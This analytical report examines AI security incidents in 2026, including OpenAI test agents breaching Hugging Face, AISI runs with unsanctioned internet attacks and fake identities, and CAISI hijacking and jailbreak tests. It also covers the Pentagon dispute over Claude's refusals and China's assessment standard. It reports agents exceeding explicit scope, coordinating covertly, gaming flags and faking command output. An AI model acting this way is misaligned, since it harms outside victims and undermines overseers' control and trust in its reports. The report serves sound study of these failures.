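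Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw. While looking for other ways to pass, agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But in their recorded reasoning, they assumed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

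On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The next day, agents found ways to read files on the company's servers and then to run their own code there, which eventually gave them access to private databases and code. Early on 12 July, most of the agents on the message board stopped running, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

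About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, or 58%, took part in the attack. The share depends on which agents are counted. The attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched, but among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The agents also recruited each other and handed out assignments, so the attack is closer to one observation than to 700. For both reasons, the 58% isn't the chance that an agent with such a task will attack a company.

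These assignments make the definition of a control incident hard to apply. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. If those other agents counted as an "adversarial source", most of the 700 would have acted on instructions and only the organisers would have caused a control incident. It makes more sense to treat the group as a whole, which the definition's phrase "one or more" agents allows.

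In the transcripts, agents described the attack in their reasoning as out of scope and joined anyway, on the grounds that it would help the group. This shows more awareness than early accounts did, which suggested that the agents may not have recognised what they were doing as wrong. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may be true.

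The investigation was unusually detailed but not fully independent. OpenAI chose which dates it covered and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report. They had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model. The transcripts were also slightly unreliable because agents had faked the results of some commands in about 7% of them, though all the faking the investigators found was small in scale.

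#### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's technical report says agents used the package store to communicate in May. On 26 June, agents gained full administrator access to it, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the store with a clean copy and resumed testing on 7 July. By the following evening, agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

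Under the October definition, the agents' takeover of an internal system in June was probably a control incident rather than a near-miss, even though nobody outside OpenAI was affected. A company that had applied this definition might have investigated the agents' behaviour as well as repairing the flaw they had used.

### The UK institute's tests

Later in July, AISI had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve two cyber ranges. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations.

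| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer, who refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it said the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

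There is less evidence about Mythos 5 than the table suggests. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The nine runs are therefore not independent, and the 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would take such actions.

The test conditions also made such behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that under these conditions the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". OpenAI says the agents' instructions identified the networks they could attack and named some systems as out of scope, but didn't specify what they could do on the internet. The agents therefore broke an implicit limit, unlike those that attacked Hugging Face despite an explicit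 one.

Such incidents can be far rarer under other conditions. Lebanon24 cites one laboratory that found six in 141,006 evaluations, or about 1 in 23,500, compared with 1 in 12 of AISI's runs. Neither rate is a reliable basis for predicting what agents will do in an ordinary office.

### Ability, disposition or a badly specified task

According to Socket, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes independent evaluations in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on open-source software maintainers. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target relies on. Astra also created fake identities, much as the agent in AISI's most serious case did.

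OpenAI's own results are more reassuring. Socket reports that in an OpenAI test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also says Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, and cites a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks as evidence that Astra is better aligned.

The two sets of results may both be right, because a model can stay within its limits in one test and exceed them in another. Comparisons between models also depend on whether evaluators count attempts or completed attacks, since a completed attack requires both an attempt and the ability to succeed:

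share of runs with a completed attack = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model attempts an unrequested attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, so it completes an attack in 4% of runs. A newer model attempts an attack in only 20% of runs but succeeds in 90% of those attempts, so it completes an attack in 18% of runs. The newer model is more dangerous even though it attempts fewer attacks, so evaluators should report attempts and completed attacks separately.

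A high rate of attempts can also reflect a badly specified task. Evaluators can test this by changing one thing at a time:

- Forbid the attack explicitly. If the attempts stop, the original instructions were probably unclear.
- Make sure that the task has a permitted solution. If the attempts stop, the agents were probably responding to an impossible task.
- Ask the agent to carry out the attack. If it fails, its low rate of completed attacks may be due to a lack of skill.

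Flawed tasks and instructions explain some of what happened in July. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and mistakes in some of AISI's instructions implied that the agent could succeed only by going out of bounds. But AISI found that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. In the Hugging Face case, explicit restrictions didn't stop them either. According to Lebanon24, OpenAI's researchers attributed that behaviour to training that had rewarded it. This suggests that the models had learned to look for forbidden routes when permitted ones failed.

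None of the tests shows how strong this tendency is in ordinary use. AISI couldn't establish when its agents' reasoning treated the targets as real and when as part of a fictional scenario. An agent that attacks a network it believes is fictional might leave a real one alone, but it could also mistake a real network for a fictional one and attack it.

### Why a capability threshold would miss this risk

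A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, usually when someone asks it to. A threshold based on skill alone would give two models with equal hacking skills the same rating, even if one stayed within its limits and the other attacked outsiders whenever it got stuck.

The threshold would also miss incidents that require little hacking skill, such as a model sending a false tip to the police or making an unauthorised payment. Some of the safeguards that a threshold triggers, such as classifiers and customer vetting, are meant to stop malicious users. Evaluators often switch the classifiers off in tests where they instruct agents to hack.

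The risk also depends on how many agents a developer runs. At a rate of 6 incidents in 141,006 runs, a developer that launched 50,000 agents could expect about two. A behaviour that is unlikely to appear in a test of 100 runs could therefore occur regularly in a large company.

Capability still affects how much damage an agent can do once it exceeds its limits. OpenAI's framework partly reflects this, since its High cyber rating also triggers protection against misaligned models inside the company. A fuller approach would also measure how often an agent exceeds its limits and restrict what it can reach when it does. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls placed on them.

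### Whether to call it security or safety

If security requires a human adversary, the Hugging Face breach was a safety failure, because nobody intended the attack. But the agents tried different methods and adapted to obstacles, as a human intruder would, so computer security methods were right for stopping them. Preventing another attack also requires work on how developers train agents.

*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" instead of using either word. The name suggests a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. It fits agents with vague instructions well, but it fits the Hugging Face breach less well because those agents also ignored an explicit restriction in their instructions.

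The choice of label can affect who investigates, and each kind of investigation could miss what another would find. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Criminal investigators look for a culprit, while a security team tries to find out whose login details the intruder used. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and, for the worst ones, to investigate the motives behind the behaviour and the training that produced those motives. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers do this or at least review the work.

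Whether an event is labeled a cybersecurity incident or a control incident also affects who must be told. Companies should meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement, but sharing further details about control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA is voluntary, according to National Law Review. A company may therefore have to report an agent that takes over a hospital's server, but not one that secretly disables its own monitor. Similarly, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents for its general guidance, but only a "possible" Part B on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

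#### Whether the guidance neglects victims

In December 2026, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga argued in TechRadar that the October document was written from the developers' point of view. He wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed about 30 incidents between July and October, that his own tally was probably over 80, and that about half of the incidents had reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, but the document is mainly for organisations that train or test agents. He also objected that the document excludes prompt injection and that its monitoring advice leaves out the accounts and access keys an agent uses to act on other companies' systems.

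One reply is that the document has a deliberately narrow purpose. CISA said it was particularly concerned with unreleased agents that have reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Victims of a break-in can already use ordinary cybersecurity guidance, which applies whether the intruder is a person or an agent. Under the document, developers should also notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with them.

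That reply is reasonable about scope, but victims still depend on developers to tell them promptly, and the practices are voluntary. The TechRadar article says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. An organisation that learned of a breach after 84 days would have six days left to save the first day's records, and one that learned after four months would already have lost them.

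## National security, foreign models and political content

A government can consider a model a threat to national security even if nobody has hijacked it, misused it or lost control of it. Officials may object to the country it comes from, the conditions its maker sets, or its answers about politics.

### The US tests of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports these results on security and political content:

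| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents following malicious instructions that derail the user's task | 12 times more likely | Baseline |
| Answering overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| Repeating inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | Baseline |

The first two results are for R1-0528, which was DeepSeek's most secure model. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. V3.1 followed phishing instructions in 48% of hijacking attempts, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

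CAISI also compared ability, price and popularity. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI "is dangerous and shortsighted".

#### Three different properties

The three results in the table measure separate properties, so a model could do well on any one and badly on the others. The hijacking result concerns the security of the model, and the jailbreaking result concerns security from misuse. The narrative test examines the content of answers to ordinary questions, with no attacker involved.

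CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a later open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The model also refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits for known flaws without stating a malicious purpose. Someone who wanted a safe email assistant would find these results reassuring, while someone worried about hackers using the model would not. The assessment has no section on political narratives.

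To score political content, CAISI asks a model politically sensitive questions and counts how many of the Party's talking points each answer agrees with. If a question has four talking points and the answer agrees with one, the answer scores 25%. The model's overall score is the average across all questions. In CAISI's evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and even lower in Spanish and Arabic.

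CAISI labels the score "censorship", but it measures agreement, so a model that declined to discuss Taiwan at all would presumably score zero. The four-to-one ratio also sounds larger than the underlying scores. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives V3.1's scores as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In English, V3.1 repeated the narratives about twice as often as the American models.

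Arguably, this is still a national security matter, because a government that influences the answers millions of foreigners receive may gradually influence their opinions. But the test measures only the answers, not their effect on opinions. It also covers only one government's narratives, so it can't show whether American models favour those of the US government.

#### Criticism and CAISI's defence

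The marketing firm Winsome Marketing objected on its blog that CAISI hadn't said which narratives it tested or how it judged accuracy, and questioned the private benchmarks CAISI had built with other federal agencies. The first objection is partly wrong, because CAISI's page on Kimi K2 Thinking refers readers to a section of the DeepSeek report that describes the method. The objection to private benchmarks is stronger, because outsiders can't check the questions, though keeping them private does stop developers from training on them.

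The comparison also treats open and closed models differently. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the results exclude any filters in DeepSeek's service. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the closed American models ran with their developers' extra classifiers on during the security and safeguard tests. CAISI acknowledges there that tests of a Chinese company's own service might give different results. Testing the weights directly is a reasonable way to measure misuse, because a criminal can download them and avoid the filters, but it is a less fair way to compare developers. The American open-weight model, gpt-oss, would have been the closest match for DeepSeek, but NIST's summary doesn't give its results separately.

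CAISI took some precautions against error. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two standard tests to make sure it was running the model properly. In its DeepSeek report, according to Daily Security Review, CAISI explained how it matched models for price and acknowledged the limits of that comparison.

None of this is enough to explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%. The results are good evidence that these DeepSeek models were easier to attack than the American models in the comparison. They are weak evidence about Chinese models in general and no evidence about "foreign AI", since CAISI tested models from only one foreign company. In the public competition described earlier, attackers hijacked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more often than the Chinese model Kimi K2. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* highlighted the phrase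 "adversary AI", which describes where the models came from and would have applied regardless of their scores.

Politics may also affect when results appear. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results were then held up inside the government. He wants faster testing, and complains that Chinese developers publish far less about their own evaluations than American developers do.

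#### From weak models to strong ones

In 2025, Lutnick presented the weakness of Chinese models as the danger, but a year later officials worried more about how capable the models were. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. NIST later estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was only about four months behind in cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

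Officials can therefore call a foreign model a security risk because it resists attacks poorly or because it is good at helping attackers. Both can be true, but they call for different responses. A company can avoid the first risk by not using the model, but that won't stop a hacker from downloading a capable model and using it against the company.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 3 March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic, an American company whose models it already used, a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides had failed to agree on limits for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

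| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Needed, according to the court | Not needed, according to the majority |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (August 2026) | Upheld by two judges to one (September 2026) |

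The courts reached opposite results from the same facts largely because one law refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person." According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, FASCSA, the broader law, covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. The appeals court held that the Pentagon could act under FASCSA even if Anthropic had no bad motive, and it didn't reject the San Francisco court's reading of the narrower law.

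#### What the Pentagon had to show

The Pentagon argued that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and that people could die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two main pieces of evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The court asked only whether the Pentagon's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because the case involved national security.

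The government had also claimed that, after delivery, Anthropic could manipulate the version of Claude it supplied to agencies, but it abandoned this claim. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the court cited.

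Anthropic argued that FASCSA also requires malice, that the Pentagon had less drastic options, and that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, agreed that the law requires malicious intent. The majority rejected all of Anthropic's arguments. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped a procedure the law requires before a company loses business, but found the error harmless. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it didn't receive the Pentagon's written determination until 19 March, 16 days after the date on it.

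The courts also disagreed about motive. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found in March that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press and hadn't shown that the company's limits might lead to sabotage. In her final ruling in August, she again found that the Pentagon had retaliated unconstitutionally. The appeals court concluded that the designation under FASCSA resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy.

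#### Whether a refusal is a security failure

The Pentagon's worry fits the standard definition of information security better than it first appears. A model that stops working during an operation, whatever the reason, has failed on availability, which is part of that definition. A military that depends on a supplier also has good reason to ask what the supplier could change later.

But a limit that a seller announces in advance differs from sabotage. Suppose an army buys lorries under a contract that says they can't exceed 100 kilometres an hour. Soldiers might die in a retreat because of the limit, and the army would be right to prefer another lorry, but few people would say the manufacturer had compromised the army's supply chain. The majority's reading could cover such a case if the army considered the limit dangerous enough. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA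 Designation* observes that the law could now apply to American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, calls the decision troubling and says it creates uncertainty for contractors.

The Pentagon could have measured some of the risk by giving Claude and its competitors several hundred realistic military tasks and counting how often each model refused. If Claude refused 5% of lawful tasks and a rival refused 4%, the Pentagon would gain very little by replacing Claude. The publicly described evidence consists of individual refusals, without a refusal rate or a comparison with other models. A test would not have settled the whole dispute, because the Pentagon also rejected Claude's contract terms, which would have applied even if the model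 never refused a task.

By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision, and the designation under FASCSA remained in force. That designation lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, although contractors need not remove them until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The San Francisco court had permanently blocked the designation under the narrower law. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal that ruling.

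### China's assessment of generative AI

In China, a company has to file its generative AI service with the authorities if the service can shape public opinion. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the assessment that companies should submit when they file. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so the legal obligation comes from the filing rules.

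Both titles contain the word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated both and mostly chose "safety", because the documents are mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. The Chinese drafters chose "security" for their own English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. An English reader could therefore take the same document for a product safety rule or a national security rule, depending on whose translation they read.

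#### Thirty-one risks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), China's current standard, lists 31 risks in five groups, with political content first.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting pornography | 50 |
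| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invading privacy, endangering health | 20 |
| Failing the needs of a specific service | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | 20 |

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least monthly. It also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions that the model should refuse and one of questions that it should answer. To pass, the model must meet three conditions:

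- On at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, at least 90% of its answers contain none of the 31 risks. Human reviewers and automatic tools both have to find this.
- It refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse.
- It refuses no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should answer.

Under the last condition, a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. So a model might have to refuse to write a slogan calling for the government's overthrow, but explain how the government works without saying anything that falls under the 31 risks.

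The standard applies similar rules to training data. A company can't use a source if more than 5% of the material sampled from it is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that the material contains a risk from the first four groups. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The 2024 version had the same 5% limit and the same number of risks.

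#### How political content counts

Political content counts toward the same security score as privacy and discrimination, so an answer that harms the national image and one that reveals a person's private details each count as one failure. But the 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together, so a model can pass even if it does badly on one of them. For example, if 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank (2.5%) were about inciting subversion, a model that failed all of those and nothing else would still score about 97.5%. The refusal test makes this less likely, but it also uses an overall percentage.

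GB/T 45654-2025 also covers computer security. Companies must check their models for backdoors, monitor for injection attacks and keep the computers used for training separate from those that serve users. Assessors check these measures mainly by reviewing records and documents, and the standard sets no minimum success rate against attacks. A model could therefore pass with a precise score for political content but no measurement of its resistance to hijacking, which is nearly the reverse of the GLM-5.2 assessment.

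The list of 31 risks does not mention malware, hacking or biological weapons, although some broader entries might cover them. The 2024 version did include an instruction for companies to watch for AI that might write malware, help make biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy itself, but this instruction was in the general provisions, not in the list of risks to score.

#### The Chinese rationale

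The current standard's introduction says a minimum standard is urgent because generative AI has created many new cybersecurity risks. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave a fuller explanation in September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), he warned that "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" could use AI to threaten the country's political, institutional and ideological security, for example by spreading political rumours with faked audio and video. In the same article he discussed cyberattacks and data leaks, and named Claude and GPT as models that could make vulnerabilities easier to find and weaponise.

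On this view, political content belongs in a security score. If the political system is one of the things to protect, a model that encourages people to overthrow it is a threat in the same sense as a model that helps them break into a power station. Chen says whose security he means and which values are at stake, which answers Baldwin's questions. The definition is clear but open to objection, because it treats peaceful criticism of a government as an attack on the country. CSET reads the standards as reflecting the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and questions how far companies will follow them in the rush to release new models.

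American and Chinese assessors can therefore score the same answer in opposite ways. An answer that repeats the Party's account of a disputed event might help a model pass the Chinese test but raise its "censorship" score on CAISI's. CAISI counts narratives it considers inaccurate or misleading, whereas the Chinese standard could also penalize an accurate statement for harming China's "national image". CAISI's results also don't decide whether an American company may release a product. But a Chinese developer that trains its model to meet the Chinese standard may do worse on CAISI's test, so CAISI may partly be measuring compliance with Chinese rules.

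### Must a government state its test?

Critics argue that "national security" lets officials condemn a model without saying what it would have to do to pass. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic supports this criticism. No level of performance would have cleared Claude, and apparently only changing the contract would have satisfied the Pentagon. The June export controls on Fable 5 were similar, since the government's first letter didn't explain the security problem.

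China's tests are public and full of numbers, but what the assessors count is vague, so a company can know how many failures it is allowed without knowing what counts as a failure. A pass mark of 90% is exact, but "harming the national image" could mean almost anything, and one of the eight political risks is simply other content that the law prohibits.

Some Chinese commentators make the same charge against the United States. The journal *Wenhua Zongheng* wrote that talk of "security threats" from Chinese AI ultimately serves to lobby for suppressing China (republished by Huxiu, 2026). It was introducing a translated report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That report does not avoid tests, however, since it asks the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, covering jailbreaks and the hijacking of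 agents.

#### Secrecy

Officials can reply that describing some threats would make them worse. If an intelligence agency published the signs of a foreign service's backdoors, the service would learn what to change. The House Committee on Homeland Security's (2026) November report on Chinese models has a classified annex, and the US framework for frontier models relies on a classified threshold.

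This justifies hiding evidence but seldom justifies hiding the standard. A government can say that it will exclude any model whose maker has to obey a foreign intelligence service, without revealing how it learned that a particular company does. A judge or inspector with the right clearance can check the evidence. Secrecy is especially hard to justify for the Anthropic designation, because both sides had described the disputed contract terms in public.

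#### Origin

The other reply is that a model's origin affects its risk in ways that tests can miss. The House committee concluded that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". It compared the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

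The argument is strongest for backdoors, which are very hard to find without the trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 50 models from suppliers under a hostile government's control has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 from other suppliers. A test finds 10% of backdoors and never flags a clean model. About 1.8% of the first group's models that pass the test have a backdoor, compared with 0.09% of the second group's. The test barely changes the odds, so a buyer should rely mostly on origin.

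If the test found 99% of backdoors, about 0.02% of the riskier group's models that passed would still have one. They would be safer than untested models from the other group. Origin therefore matters most where tests are poor, and much less for a property that testers can measure directly, such as how often a public attack hijacks an agent.

The risks also depend on how people use a model. Someone who sends documents to a service in China has to consider who can read them there. Running downloaded weights on an isolated computer avoids that problem, though a backdoor would still be a concern. An official who bans a model because of its origin should say which of these risks the ban addresses.

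A model's country of origin can also be a misleading guide to its risks. The Straits Times reported that researchers had found many cases of agents powered by Chinese models deceiving users and getting around restrictions, but no evidence that these agents had independently escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies had. A buyer who checked only where a model came from would have overlooked the risk of escape in the American models. The difference may partly reflect how much each country's companies disclose.

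The House committee's claim about hidden differences could also become impossible to disprove. If a failed test counts against a Chinese model and a passed test is taken to show only that the test was inadequate, testing can't change anyone's mind. To avoid this, officials would have to say in advance what evidence would lower their estimate of the risk, such as finding nothing suspicious in the training data, or finding no backdoors with a method that has detected ones deliberately planted in other models.

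## What each definition requires before release

A definition of security affects a release when a law or an agreement attaches a duty to it, such as testing the model, showing someone the results, or delaying the release. These duties vary with the definition. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government asks developers to let it examine models that are good at hacking. The EU's AI Act also covers the risk that a model helps people hack, but it requires developers to protect the model itself and to check for several other dangers as well.

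### How a model becomes "covered"

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified tests and threshold for covered frontier models. Before deciding which models qualify, the NSA's director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The section also required agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask for a decision and give the government access.

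The definition in Section 3 of the order covers only hacking ability. A model that couldn't hack would fall outside it even if the model could help someone make a biological weapon or any spammer could hijack it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published the day President Trump signed the order, lists a wider range of concerns about increasingly capable systems, including "cyber offense, biological misuse, autonomy, alignment."

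The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. It gives protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example of security, although the tests in section 3 don't cover that. However, a presidential memorandum three days after the order told national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt themselves is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

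Coverage doesn't count against a model, since Section 2 of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the order as an attempt to give defenders a head start. He doubts that they can make full use of it, because finding flaws is often easier than fixing them, and places like school districts and water plants struggle to install fixes.

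His colleague Vinh Nguyen thinks the hardest task is deciding what to cover. He would judge the whole system, because a model that looks unremarkable when tested alone could become a potent hacking tool when connected to other software. Dangerous models go unreviewed if the definition is too narrow, but a definition that is too broad overloads the few people who can do the reviews.

### What the 30 days mean

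Under the order, access to a model lasts for "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer a week. That period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies, which may be well before the public gets it. Semafor reported instead that developers are being asked to submit their most powerful models "30 days before releasing them", and many other accounts say much the same.

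Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order's wording, the government could have access from 1 September, 61 days before the public release. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, its access would begin on 2 October, a day after the banks and power companies got the model, and any danger the reviewers found would already be on those companies' computers.

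The order doesn't specify when the period starts if a developer has no trusted partners and releases directly to the public. It also doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. It sets no pass mark, gives the government no power to delay a release and offers no appeal. Ferren says an earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, and that Trump nearly issued it in May but withdrew it over concerns about competition with China.

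Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3 but not under other laws, which they used ten days later to impose export controls on Fable 5.

### The framework that nobody published

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also wouldn't say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in Lawfare (*The Many Open Questions*). Conner asks whether the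 framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to Britain's AISI because it relies on early access to American models.

Reports differ on the framework's scope. Semafor relayed a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. But in late August a senior official said the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Both could be true if the agency wants to look at every model but expects to designate only a few.

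The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. Outsiders can't judge whether the criteria are too narrow without seeing them. The service also warned that the government would be collecting sensitive details about models, which hackers might try to steal. The review could therefore make models less secure, even though it is meant to prevent misuse.

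### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages before the framework existed. On 26 June, five weeks before the agencies' deadline, it gave the model to a small group of trusted partners. It said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, had told officials who the partners were, and was limiting the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

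*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The limited stage had lasted 12 days by then, which is shorter than the 30 days in the order, but the order's 30 days are for the government to examine a model before trusted partners get it. With GPT-5.6, the partners already had the model while the public waited for the government's agreement, a step that section 3 doesn't mention.

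De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that nobody had defined when the time limit began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it expired. She also reports that roughly 100 organisations had approved access that summer, and that the government hadn't published the criteria for choosing them.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Adam Conner wrote both its article and the one in Lawfare, so the two don't count as independent support. His argument runs roughly as follows:

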